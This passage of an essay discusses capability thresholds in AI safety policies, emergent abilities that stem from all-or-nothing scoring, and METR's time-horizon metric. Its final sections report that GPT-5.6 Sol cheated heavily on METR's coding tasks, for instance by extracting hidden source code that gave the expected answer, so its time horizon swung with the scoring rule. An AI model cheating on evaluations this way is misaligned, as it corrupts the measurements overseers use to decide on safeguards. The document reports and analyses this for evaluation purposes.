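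Nothing in the feedback equations changes at a speed-up of two. A company could cross this threshold while r · e · c is below 1, as in the example above, or reach self-sustaining acceleration while progress is still slow. The threshold is a choice, like a speed limit. A car at 51 km/h is hardly more dangerous than one at 49, but with a limit of 50, drivers and police know in advance what to do. Similarly, a company can commit to certain safeguards at a given capability level before it has a commercial reason to argue that they aren't needed.

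A threshold used for decisions doesn't have to match a sharp change in nature, but people need to be able to tell when a system has crossed it. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached its threshold for AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition, while Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it already had.

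They could disagree because estimates can fall on either side of the threshold. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made research 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. If progress tripled, the top of METR's range, the figure is 2.6. A company that wanted to be fairly sure of acting in time would therefore have to act when the upper end of the range reaches the threshold, even if its best estimate is still well below it.

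OpenAI's policy defines a Critical level for several kinds of risk. In September 2026, the company declared that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level for cybersecurity and limited access to the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels concern chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't reached CB-2, although it said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Skill at planning an attack can improve gradually, so deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold takes judgement.

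### Jumps that depend on the score

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models improve. If a task has 30 steps and a model independently gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p³⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 29.97 | 97% |

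As accuracy on each step goes from 90% to 99%, the average number of correct steps rises by a tenth, but the chance of complete success rises about 17-fold. Someone who records only complete successes could mistake steady improvement for a sudden new ability.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly above certain sizes. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that scores with partial credit improved smoothly.

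Scoring doesn't explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did no better than chance on some tasks until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used continuous scores. This is closer to a simple threshold, because it involves one measurable quantity and the level was the same for models of different sizes.

Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, describes another case. Small networks learning clock arithmetic first memorise their training examples, and only much later do they abruptly learn to answer new questions. He notes that researchers are still investigating the detailed mechanism. He also proposes general thresholds for learning systems, but this proposal is speculative.

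A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter in practice. A company that needs all 30 steps to be right gets little use from the 90% model and a lot from the 99% one. But the critical accuracy depends on the length of the task. For an even chance of complete success, a model needs about 93% accuracy per step on a 10-step task, 97.7% on a 30-step task and 99.8% on a 300-step task.

In all three cases, the average number of errors per task is about 0.7. The success rate falls gradually as that average rises, from about 61% at 0.5 errors to 37% at one and 5% at three. This single variable therefore describes tasks of different lengths well, but it has no sharp threshold.

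### Three time horizons for one model

METR tries to summarise a model's ability in one number, the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

METR (2026) had trouble applying this to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts.

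| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer notes that under this rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If a safety policy required action at 40 hours, Sol would be well below that threshold under METR's usual rule and well above it under the other two rules.

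METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

A natural latent should be recoverable from separate parts of the evidence, so leaving out some attempts shouldn't change it much. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating made Sol's estimated time horizon six times as large, partly because it removed all the data from several of the longest and most informative tasks. The time horizon may still be a good summary for models that cheat less or for a test with more long tasks, but for Sol it depended too much on the scoring rule to show whether the model had crossed a threshold.
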